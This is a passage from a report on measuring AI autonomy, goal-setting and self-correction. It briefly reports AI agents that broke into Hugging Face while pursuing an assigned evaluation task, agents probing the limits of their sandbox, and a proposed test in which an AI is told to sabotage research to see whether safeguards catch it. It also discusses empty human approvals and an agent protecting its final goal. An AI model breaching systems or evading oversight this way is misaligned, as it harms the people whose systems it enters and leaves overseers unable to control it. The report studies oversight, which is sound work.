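Many published scales of autonomy describe how closely someone supervises a system, not what happens to its output. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts a scale for self-driving cars, and the result is similar to Morris and colleagues' levels, which describe who leads a task. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 has a similar scale for automation, summarised in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024).

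| Level | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | ISO/IEC 22989: automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: the system acts only as the principal dictates | None: the operator fully controls the system |
| 1 | Restricted: it does one task, and the principal directly oversees the rest | Assistance: it assists an operator |
| 2 | Partial: it does a range of tasks, and the principal stays ready to take over | Partial: it does some sub-functions alone but stays under outside control |
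| 3 | Intermediate: it does most tasks but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Conditional: it performs a specific job continuously, and an outside agent stands ready to take over |
| 4 | High: it does all tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | High: it does parts of its mission without outside intervention |
| 5 | Full: it can do all tasks without oversight or control | Full: it can do its entire mission without outside intervention |

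These levels are useful for deciding how much supervision to arrange, but we can't use them to calculate how much less work a system would do without human input. For example, a Level 3 agent needs its principal's input on critical decisions. Without that input, it might still do most of a project if those decisions come at the end, but it would get nothing done if the first step is a critical decision.

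ISO/IEC 22989 also defines autonomy, and its requirements are stricter than those for its top level of automation. An autonomous system must be capable of "modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A delivery robot that completed every delivery alone would be fully automated under the standard, but it would not be autonomous unless it could also decide to do something other than deliver parcels. The standard's "autonomy" is therefore what this report earlier called strong autonomy, while full automation requires only weak autonomy.

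The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a simpler scale with four levels, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces. At the first level, the system recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. At the second, the system acts only if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the fourth, it acts with no human involvement. An owner could move the same agent from the second level to the fourth by changing a setting.

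### Able, allowed or impossible to supervise

Scales of how much human input a system needs tend not to distinguish between a system that can work unsupervised, one that is allowed to, and one that nobody could supervise. All three might lack human oversight, but for different reasons.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define their top level by what a system is *able* to do without oversight or control, and then say that full autonomy entails the loss of the principal's control. That doesn't follow from ability alone, because the principal loses control only by giving it up or being unable to exercise it. A hospital, for example, can still supervise or suspend a surgeon who is able to operate without supervision.

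In practice, a system can also have one of the three properties without another. A company can let a poor customer-service bot send emails that nobody checks, so the bot has permission to work alone but not the competence. An agent that produces bad code faster than its reviewers can read it can't be supervised properly, but nobody would call it competent to work alone.

Ability and permission need separate evidence. How well AI performs without people, as in the removal test, is evidence of ability. For permission, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies keep lists of the actions their AI systems may take with different levels of human review, including none.

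*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) explains that an agent's permissions on paper can differ from its permissions in practice. If a person approves everything as a formality, the agent already has more autonomy than the company's policy states. A company can check for this by measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It can also submit proposals that contain serious errors, with the resulting actions blocked, to see whether reviewers notice. Empty approvals inflate a count of human interventions, even though the system would work just as well without the person who gives them.

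The hardest of the three to test is whether anyone could supervise a system. Chan and colleagues separate the capacity for oversight, such as expertise and monitoring tools, from the oversight that people actually carry out. A company whose excellent reviewers have no time for reviews has the capacity but doesn't use it. Chan and colleagues propose, as one test, instructing an AI to sabotage research in a controlled experiment and recording how often the company's safeguards catch it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that this tests whether safeguards detect sabotage, not whether the staff understand the work. The objection seems right, because safeguards might catch every act of sabotage in a laboratory where nobody could any longer explain the experiments.

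### How the measurement goes wrong

A removal test can end before failures accumulate. Cotra guessed that if AI agents replaced everyone in AI research, they would get "catastrophically stuck" and progress would stop within weeks. If output stayed normal for two weeks and then fell to zero, a two-week test would measure a loss of 0%, while a year-long test would measure a loss of 96%. Short tests are especially misleading for research, because results in the first weeks may come from experiments that people designed before they left.

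A short test can also exaggerate dependence, because when people leave suddenly, the remaining systems have had no chance to take over their jobs. For this reason, when Greenblatt considers whether AI could run factories, mines and the rest of its own supply chain, he allows a brief period for repurposing robots and manufacturing capacity. A careful tester would report how output changed over time, since an early dip followed by a recovery suggests much less dependence than a slow collapse.

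Human work is also easy to overlook. Greenblatt ran AI agents on two very large software projects, aiming for almost full autonomy, and judged that the agents completed 3 to 12 months' worth of useful human work. But he had first spent one to two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, which metrics to use and what infrastructure to build on. During the runs, he reminded the AI of its priorities, nudged it to keep going and told it to clean up its code, which he had already asked for in his instructions.

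He was open about all this, and he reused much of the guidance on other tasks. Measured in hours, his written guidance amounted to less than half of one per cent of even three months' full-time work. The removal test would give a different picture. Without a goal or a metric the agents would have had nothing to aim at, so removing all the guidance might have eliminated the entire output. Removing only the reminders would have reduced the output by some smaller amount, which nobody measured. The reduction probably wasn't zero, since according to Redwood Research's post the AI tended to consider itself finished before it had tried serious improvements.

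Benchmarks don't remove these problems. Chan and colleagues note that real research has vaguer aims, longer projects and messier feedback than a benchmark, and needs coordination between projects. A person who writes a clear benchmark problem has already turned a vague aim into a task. An AI's solo score can therefore be accurate and still overstate how well it would do without that person's help.

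AIs may also reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Cotra observes that nobody would bother to hand research over to AIs as soon as they might barely manage it. At stage 1 of the invented example, the company would have to give up 98% of its output to confirm that its AIs could produce the other 2%.

Without a test, people have to rely on judgment, and even careful judgment can change quickly. In January 2026, Cotra thought progress would "basically grind to a halt" without technical staff. By March, she had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecasts of AI's software skills were much too conservative. In her post on the six milestones, she still thought AI research had not reached adequacy, but said she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn it had.

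A company could run a cheaper trial by sending one research team away for a month and leaving its AIs to continue the work. The result would be informative, but it would probably understate how much the AIs depend on people, because they could still use tools, data and fixes from the company's other human teams.

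## Testing whether a system can set its own goals

A system that sets its own goals has strong autonomy. Mollick's newsletter agent had only the weak kind, since the goal was his.

As Totschnig (2020) points out in *Fully Autonomous AI*, engineers usually mean the weak kind and philosophers the strong kind. Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it picks its own manoeuvres, although its purpose of driving safely and efficiently to a destination never changes. Philosophers follow Immanuel Kant, for whom autonomy meant to "give oneself the law". Totschnig's example is an agent that decides by itself to devote its efforts to knowledge or justice. (He calls this "full autonomy", but it covers only self-direction.)

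Giving oneself a law, in Kant's sense, requires more than picking a goal. A law is a principle that someone sticks to and can give reasons for, so a program that picked a new goal at random each day would not be giving itself a law.

### Would a rational agent change its final goal?

Several well-known writers on AI risk have argued that a rational machine would never have strong autonomy. Totschnig attributes this view to Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, among others, and calls their reasoning the finality argument:

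1. A rational agent has a final goal, which all its other goals serve.
2. It judges every action by how much the action helps to achieve that goal.
3. Changing the final goal is an action too, and it makes the current goal less likely to be achieved.
4. So a rational agent never changes its final goal.

Bostrom's example is an AI whose final goal is to make paper clips. Suppose it will make 1,000 clips if it keeps this goal, but 5,000 staples and 10 clips if it switches to wanting staples. It has to decide while it still wants only clips, so it compares 1,000 clips with 10 and keeps its goal, even though it would prefer the 5,000 staples after switching.

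The word "never" is too strong. If someone credibly offered to make a million clips on condition that the AI stopped caring about clips, the same reasoning would favour the change. A more serious problem is that step 1 assumes the agent is built with a well-defined final goal. The argument's defenders accept that people often aren't like this. When someone gives up a political cause for family life, they say, a mix of instincts and social influences has shifted, and the person never had a truly final goal. They expect machines to fit the assumption better because engineers can program them with a well-defined goal. But nobody writes a final goal into a language model as a line of code, so it is unclear whether step 1 describes today's agents.

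Totschnig disputes a different assumption, that an agent's goals are separate from its beliefs about the world. He argues that beliefs affect both what a goal means and whether the agent considers it valid.

His argument about meaning builds on a puzzle from Steve Petersen, who asks whether the objects an AI was making would still be paper clips once it had used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. If the AI decided that they were not, it would stop well short of converting the universe. A more technical description of the goal doesn't remove the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, if we found an old instruction to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released, we would have to give up or guess what the writer would have wanted had they known that phlogiston doesn't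 exist.

Totschnig is probably right that goals can shift in this way, but the shift isn't self-direction. If a client's plans call for a material that no longer exists, the builder has to reinterpret them, but the project is still the client's. Totschnig replies that we can't predict how a superhuman AI would understand our words, so for practical purposes it would be determining its own goal. That is a good reason to worry about such an AI, but being unpredictable doesn't make a system self-directed, any more than it does the weather.

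Totschnig argues that a general AI would understand what goals are, including that a goal is valid only if some value supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised. He thinks this holds whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the individual will.

Totschnig's argument, which he calls "incontrovertible", needs the further premise that an agent will abandon a goal it sees no justification for, and that premise is weak. A football fan can know that he supports his club only because he grew up near its ground, and go on supporting it. An AI might likewise explain well why paper clips don't matter and then return to making them. Some people sometimes do abandon goals they can't justify, but Bostrom answers that an AI need not resemble us.

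The finality argument gives good reason to expect that an agent with a fixed final goal will protect it, but Totschnig gives good reason to doubt that every agent that learns will have such a goal. Neither argument shows whether a particular system has one.

### Machines built to generate goals

For years, engineers have been building programs that generate goals. Most of these use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Normally the engineers decide what earns a reward. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that set their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them. Colas and colleagues call these agents *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end".

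An autotelic agent has a goal generator, which picks a goal such as moving a block to a certain spot. A goal-conditioned policy then picks each action in light of both the current situation and the goal. Finally, an internal reward function scores the result. In symbols, a goal is a pair

g = (z, R)

where z is a compact description of the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. The policy takes the situation s and the description z and returns an action. After each attempt the agent updates its policy, and more advanced agents also update how they describe and choose goals. They can learn from failures by relabelling them. For example, a throw that misses the basket and hits the wall is a successful attempt at hitting the wall.

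The designers still have to decide how the generator picks. One approach, which *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) mentions, is to base the choice on learning progress. The agent favours goals at which it is improving, so it spends little time on what it has mastered or can't yet do. Here is an invented example with three goals:

| Goal | Success in the previous 20 attempts | Success in the latest 20 attempts | Change |
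|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| Stack two blocks | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Stack ten blocks | 0% | 5% | +5 points |

The agent picks the goal with the largest change in success rate, so it practises stacking two blocks. Suppose its success rate on that task later levels off at 90%, while its success rate at stacking ten blocks rises from 5% to 15%. The changes are now 0 and 10 points, so the agent switches to stacking ten. It also has to try a random goal now and then, or it would never detect progress on goals it isn't practising. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes the result as a "self-curriculum" that moves from easier to harder goals.

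An agent that chooses to stack ten blocks without being told to still makes that choice using a rule its designers wrote. In the simplest autotelic agents, which are agents that set their own goals, the designers also write the list of possible goals and the rewards.

Whether a system counts as autotelic can depend on where we draw the agent's boundary. Before each training episode, a mechanism in the reinforcement-learning program Agent57 chooses how to weigh internal rewards against external ones. Agent57's creators treated this mechanism as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that if we count it as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic without any change to the program.

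Totschnig would not count the block-stacking agent as strongly autonomous. He objects to an earlier model of agents that set their own "agenda of goals" because a fixed ordering of preferences determined what went on the agenda. The block-stacking agent's goals are likewise subordinate to a rule it can't change.

Having its rule chosen by someone else doesn't by itself prevent a system from directing itself. Evolution gave people curiosity and hunger, and parents and schools gave us many of our ambitions. If outside origins ruled out self-direction, no person would have it. Designers have purposes and evolution doesn't, but that difference doesn't rule out self-direction either, because parents have purposes too. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family shop still directs her own life if she can think about whether to keep the shop and act on her conclusion.

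The shopkeeper's daughter and the block-stacking agent differ in what they can revise. She can question her ambition itself, and people who use contraception defy the evolutionary process that shaped their desires. The agent can drop a goal but can't question whether learning progress is worth pursuing. Human revision has limits too, since we judge some of our values by others we never chose. Self-direction is therefore a matter of degree, and a judge should ask how many of its goals a system can revise, including the higher ones, and whether it revises them for reasons.

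### What language-model agents do without a task

A language model can propose its own goals in words, so it needs no special rule for choosing them. Researchers can therefore run a model without giving it a task and observe what it does.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for 18 runs of ten cycles. The agents could do little besides store memories and message a human operator. At the end of each cycle, an agent wrote a note that became its starting point for the next.

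The agents carried out projects in seven of the 18 runs, experimented on themselves in four, and philosophised about their own nature in the other seven. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. In one project, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 studied ant colonies, invented an algorithm based on "negative pheromones" and wrote code for it. It couldn't run the code, so it reasoned through the program and found four bugs.

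This consistency suggests that training gives models different default interests, which is also Szeider's explanation. But he ran each model only three times, with settings that keep random variation low. The agents also had instructions that ruled out doing nothing. The prompt said they could do what they wanted, but it also described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them that they "must proactively choose what to explore".

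A larger experiment with plainer prompts found much less activity. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten models the files of four fictional public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing. The files contained problems that an attentive employee might take up, including overdue reviews and gaps in the records. Each model ran 15 times with each of four prompts in each setting, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns. One prompt assigned a summary. The other three, including "Do what you want" and "You have no assigned task," let the agent choose what to do.

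| | Three open prompts (1,800 runs) | Assigned summary (600 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the service's records | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Produced something or set itself a task | 18.7% | 86.0% |

In 80.3% of the open runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it ran out of turns or time. In 32.4%, it stated that it needed an instruction. The harness had no way for it to request one, so some of the apparent idleness may have been an attempt to consult someone.

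The models varied widely in how often they produced anything under the open prompts. Google's Gemma 3 12B never did, while Apertus 8B, a small open model, did in 90% of runs. But Apertus wrote only filler in more than half of its runs under these prompts, so a high rate of activity is weak evidence that an agent has a goal.

Most of these models were small or old by late 2026, and a stronger one behaved very differently in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with some blocks, a rock and a ring, and left each there for 30 hours. Every hour the island returned to its starting state and the agent lost its working context, but it kept its notes. The agents climbed hills, built towers, went bowling with the rock and tested how thrown objects move. One drew a different figure with blocks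 in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its notes for shapes it hadn't yet made.

Another agent had recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon". It later noticed that the cycles had been too short for real catches, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter criteria. Nobody had asked it to juggle or to check its record. But the agent kept its goal and changed only its standard of success, so the episode is better evidence of self-correction than of strong autonomy.

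The agents on the island also had some guidance, even though they were given no task. Their instructions described them as curious and easily bored, and the harness prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents with a shorter prompt and no personality description, and a judge should give those runs more weight than the main 13.

The stronger model, the description and the more inviting world could each explain why these agents were busier than those in the public-service experiment. The model probably explains part of the difference. Cloos and colleagues had another AI rate three Claude models for signs of play. With the same description and island, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

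Two other studies show why activity without a task can be misleading evidence that a system sets its own goals. In *GenericAgent* (2026), an agent worked overnight after its user had been away for 30 minutes. Nobody gave it a task, but it chose its work from built-in routines for patrol and self-improvement. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the agents' task description with "xxxx" partway through a job. Agents could still carry on, sometimes after acknowledging that the task was missing. They had the history of earlier actions and a list of available ones, which can be enough for a language model to continue.

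### A procedure for the judge

A judge who wants to know whether a system sets its own goals can take five steps.

1. **Check that it can pursue a goal at all.** Give it an ordinary task first, because an agent that can't operate its tools will look idle for the wrong reason. In an earlier experiment without the public-service files, more than half of Gemma's turns were unreadable to the harness, so its inactivity there meant little. It also helps to change details that don't matter to the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) did this with an agent that had to reach a target on a grid. The agent coped well with irrelevant changes, but objects that merely looked like goals could distract it.

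2. **Remove the task and every substitute for it.** Look for personality descriptions, built-in routines, automatic messages and replies from an operator. One of Szeider's agents asked the operator about its purpose and learned that it was there to explore freely. After that, exploring was partly the operator's idea.

3. **Vary the prompt.** Use several wordings with the same meaning and run each many times. Kozachek and Srivastava tried this with two models. In one setting, the share of runs in which Qwen2.5 7B said it needed an instruction was 60% under the original prompt, 0% under one rewording and 100% under another. A goal that comes and goes like this probably comes from the wording.

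4. **See whether the goal persists.** Interrupt the agent, clear its context and offer it something else to do. Mere repetition doesn't count, and neither does the behaviour of a model that rereads the same files for 50 turns. Notes need special care, because an agent that reads "draw a new shape today" in its own file is following an instruction, even if it wrote the instruction itself. Cloos and colleagues erased a technique from one agent's notes, and the average number of towers it built fell from six to two. A judge could erase a goal in the same way and see whether the agent arrives at it again.

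5. **Give it reasons to change.** Tell some copies of the agent something that bears on the goal, such as that the tower it is building will block another agent's only path. Tell other copies something equally long but irrelevant. If both groups abandon the tower, the agent is merely distractible. If neither does, the goal may be a habit. If only the first group changes course and can explain why, the agent is probably responding to reasons.

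The results might be read as follows:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It completes assigned tasks but idles without one | Weak autonomy only |
| It acts without a task, but its goals change with the wording | The prompt is supplying the goals |
| It keeps one goal under every wording and ignores good reasons to drop it | A fixed tendency from training or design |
| It keeps a goal under every wording and revises it only for good reasons | Some degree of strong autonomy |

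Even the last result could be imitation, because a language model is trained on many accounts of people changing their minds for good reasons. The judge can make this less likely by using unfamiliar situations and checking that the agent's later actions match its explanation. It also matters which goals change, because an agent that switches from building towers to building bridges has revised its goals less than one that concludes it should stop building and help someone.

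None of the three no-task experiments included the fifth step as a controlled comparison. The experiments are good evidence that some agents can invent activities and continue them for hours, but much weaker evidence that the agents can judge whether those activities are worth doing.

### Why disobedience is poor evidence

Disobedience does not prove that a system has goals of its own. An agent can break a rule because it misunderstood the rule, because another instruction conflicts with it, or because breaking it helps with the assigned task. A courier who speeds to deliver a parcel on time breaks the law to serve the employer's goal. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Those agents seemed to be pursuing the task OpenAI had assigned them in an evaluation.

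Minor rule-breaking can be even less meaningful. Kozachek and Srivastava counted how often agents tested the limits of their environment and found that most cases were mundane, such as trying to load blocked software. One model tested limits about three times per turn-limited run under the original wording and almost never under a rewording with the same meaning. This makes a settled wish to escape an unlikely explanation.

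Obedience is equally poor evidence that a system lacks self-direction. A volunteer firefighter follows orders because she decided the work was worth doing. To tell her apart from someone who would follow any order, we would have to see how she responds to a bad order or a good reason to quit.

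## Testing whether a system can find and repair its own errors

To correct itself, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, locate the mistake, repair it and confirm that the repair works. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures noticing, locating and repairing separately, because an agent can be good at one and bad at another. A tester can check each step by giving the agent the results of the earlier steps.

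| Step | A way to test it | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Mix sound and faulty work and ask which is which | The agent approves a faulty spreadsheet |
| Locate | Reveal that there is an error, but not where | It blames the wrong formula |
| Repair | Point to the faulty formula | Its new formula is wrong too |
| Confirm | Offer good and bad repairs | It accepts a bad repair or rewrites a good one |

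A test that scores only the finished work, such as a spreadsheet, can't distinguish an agent that could fix any error but never notices one from an agent that can't fix errors, because both leave the same errors in.

The tester also has to know where the agent's evidence of an error comes from. It may come from an outside signal, such as a failed test, a measurement or a compiler's error message. Or the agent may just reread its work and think again, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that gains from outside feedback don't necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

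Both kinds count as self-correction, provided that no person points out the error. It would be odd to forbid an AI from using tools to check its work when a carpenter may use a tape measure. But if a person wrote the tests for the particular job, they have in effect pointed out some of the errors in advance. A tester should therefore record who wrote the tests as well as who ran them.

### How errors add up over a long task

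Suppose an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share c of those errors. The chance that it completes n steps with no error left is

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

If the agent errs on 1% of steps, its repair rate makes an enormous difference to the length of task it can complete:

| Share of errors repaired | Steps at which half of tasks succeed | Steps at which 80% succeed |
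|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 69 | about 22 |
| 90% | about 690 | about 220 |
| 99% | about 6,900 | about 2,200 |

An agent therefore doesn't have to be nearly perfect to do long tasks, as long as it catches nearly all its mistakes.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that e and c stay constant, that any remaining error ruins the task, and that the agent never damages correct work while trying to improve it. The last assumption matters a great deal. If the agent spoils a share f of its correct steps, the chance of failure at each step becomes e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f. With e = 1%, c = 90% and f = 1%, the success rate falls to half at about 63 steps, compared with 69 without any checking. Correct steps are 99 times as common as errors in this example, so spoiling even a small share of them can cancel out the benefit of a high repair rate. Checking helps here only if the agent spoils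 fewer than about one in 110 correct steps.

Errors often aren't independent either. An agent that misreads its instructions may make 50 related mistakes in one run and none in the next, so more runs are error-free than the formula predicts from the average error rate. But the related mistakes may be harder to notice because they are consistent with one another.

### Early results on reflection alone

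In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. In a second version, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | When researchers stopped it at the right answer |
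|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Reviewing answers lowered every score unless the researchers decided for the model when to stop. On school maths, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. The wrong options in the multiple-choice common-sense questions often looked relevant, so asking the model to reconsider could push it towards one of them.

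Huang and colleagues also found that a poor first prompt can make self-correction look better than it is. An earlier study had asked models to write text using 20 to 30 listed concepts, without clearly stating that they had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues repeated it, self-correction raised the share of concepts used from 53% to 61.1%. When the first prompt clearly asked for all the concepts, the models used 81.8% of them before self-correction and 75.1% after.

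A 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reached a similar conclusion. It found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves in general tasks. Prompting did work in a few tasks that were unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those with answers that split into parts that can be checked separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback or large-scale extra training. The bottleneck was producing good feedback on the first answer, which corresponds to noticing and locating errors.

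Google DeepMind researchers then trained models to correct themselves with a method called SCoRe, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). A model attempts a problem twice, and training rewards correct answers, with a bonus for improving on the first attempt. Without the bonus and other safeguards, a model tends to learn to give its best answer first and then barely change it.

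On a set of maths problems, the original model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After SCoRe training, accuracy rose between attempts, from 60% to 64.4%. Most of the improvement came from leaving correct answers alone. The original model changed about 30% of its correct first answers to wrong ones and the trained model about 2%, while the share of wrong answers fixed rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. The training relied on an answer checker, although the model had no access to one in the test. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, so later rounds might not work as well.

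### Reasoning models and the word "Wait"

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better, or because it knows better but doesn't use the knowledge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by showing models the same mistake in two places. In one version a user claimed, for example, that 1 + 1 = 3, and in the other the claim appeared at the start of the model's own answer. Tsui defined the blind spot as

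blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

A model that recovered from 80% of errors in users' messages but only 28% of identical errors in its own answers would have a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate would be 65% lower for its own errors. The average blind spot across 14 models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced that average by 89.3% without further training, so these models often had the knowledge needed to correct their errors.

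The 14 models didn't include reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models had little or no blind spot, and some did better on their own errors than on the user's. Tsui attributes the difference largely to training data. At least half of the examples in typical datasets for ordinary models contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", while typical examples from reasoning models contained dozens. When Tsui trained an ordinary model on 5,306 examples from a reasoning dataset, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

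The title of the 2023 paper therefore no longer holds for reasoning models, at least for mistakes like these. But Tsui planted these mistakes, and models find it harder to catch their own. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

Stronger models may be worse at repairing their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that weaker models corrected their errors without outside help at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It suggests that strong models make fewer easy mistakes, so the errors that remain are deeper. If so, a low repair rate doesn't by itself make a model less reliable. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers few models.

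Newer methods help a model locate its errors. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) splits reasoning into separate thoughts, so that a model can return to the last correct one and try again from there. Performance rose by 20% to 40% when a perfect checker verified the model's answers. The method still produced a net gain without the checker, while other self-correction systems could introduce more errors than they fixed. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to reason well one step at a time before training them to detect and fix errors, because mistakes in judging a step and in rewriting it may compound.

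### Long programming tasks with easy checks

In software work, tests can provide the outside signals that reflection lacks. In Redwood Research's 2026 account, Greenblatt describes agents that write tests, run their program against them, fix what fails and repeat. An agent working this way can make many bad decisions and still finish, because each new round of tests gives it another chance to recover.

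He estimated in March 2026 that the best public models could complete half of the programming tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, if the tasks needed few new ideas and the results could be checked easily with few resources. He put this task length at roughly 20 times what the same models managed on METR's more varied tasks, and thought more than 100 times was plausible.

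Repairing errors can make such long tasks possible. Under the error formula, the number of steps at which half of tasks succeed is roughly 0.69 ÷ [e(1 − c)], where e is the error rate per step and c is the share of errors repaired. This number doubles whenever the share of unrepaired errors halves, and it grows without limit as c approaches 100%. Greenblatt likewise writes that sufficient generality and error recovery would allow an infinite time horizon.

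Greenblatt's agents fell far short of that. The software they produced had bugs, missing features and poor code, and he thought the tasks they could complete 90% of the time were much shorter. They also made mistakes that would be obvious to a person with little knowledge of the project, often because they had lost track of its wider purpose. It is much harder to write a test for whether a feature was worth building than for whether a program crashes. Greenblatt considered poor judgment the biggest obstacle in his attempts to automate research.

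### What time horizons show about reliability

METR's time horizons give a broader view of reliability. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in time horizons partly to models' greater reliability and better ability to adapt to mistakes.

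In the January 2026 estimates from METR (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019, and about every 89 days from 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Horizons are much shorter when a higher success rate is required. Ord (2025) notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 15. He compares this with a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human. If its success rate is 50% on one-day tasks, it is 25% on two-day tasks. This is the error formula with minutes in place of steps, and it predicts an 80% horizon about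 a third as long as the 50% one. The measured ratio was about a quarter, which was close enough for Ord to suggest that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

He also noticed that people did better on long tasks than they would have at a constant failure rate. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded on more than 20% of tasks that long. They may have been better at correcting themselves. But the data also mixed people of different ability, and the stronger ones would account for more of the successes on long tasks.

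The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons has since widened for some models. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for a 50% success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes for an 80% success rate, a ratio of almost 14 to one. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but it was far from the three to one that Ord's simple model predicts.

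Differences between tasks could explain much of this gap. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So its 50% horizon didn't mean it had an even chance on each task of that length. A manager could rely on such a model for some jobs and should never give it others, although it might be hard to know in advance which was which.

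Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, explains why the horizon curve can't show that agents recover well once they are under way. Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on, which might suggest good recovery. But a mix of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall with task length even when it is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance on a hard one, and half the tasks are of each kind. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks. If every task had that same 70% chance per hour, it would complete 24% of four-hour tasks, but the mixture gives 36%.

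Repeated runs show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs gives some evidence against a falling failure rate in five leading models, but the result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. On METR's newer set of tasks, the result also depends on how METR obtained the times humans took. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths.

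*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to that by generating tasks of different lengths within the same family. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task family, the success rate fell by a roughly constant proportion with each added step, as the error formula predicts. In the other eight, accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply, so the chance of failure can't have been the same at every step.

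Even a perfect fit to success rates wouldn't show how well an agent corrects itself. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs nothing would have the same success rate at every task length as one that errs on 10% and repairs nine-tenths of its mistakes, because both leave errors on 1% of steps. Only a record of errors and repairs could distinguish them.

METR's measurements have other limits. Its tasks are mostly self-contained software work that a computer can score, and agents do worse on messier work. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would need many more tasks, most of them very short. An agent that fails one time in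 five clearly needs correction, so the missing figure leaves a large gap in the evidence about whether an agent can work without it.

### Why a second look can miss the same error

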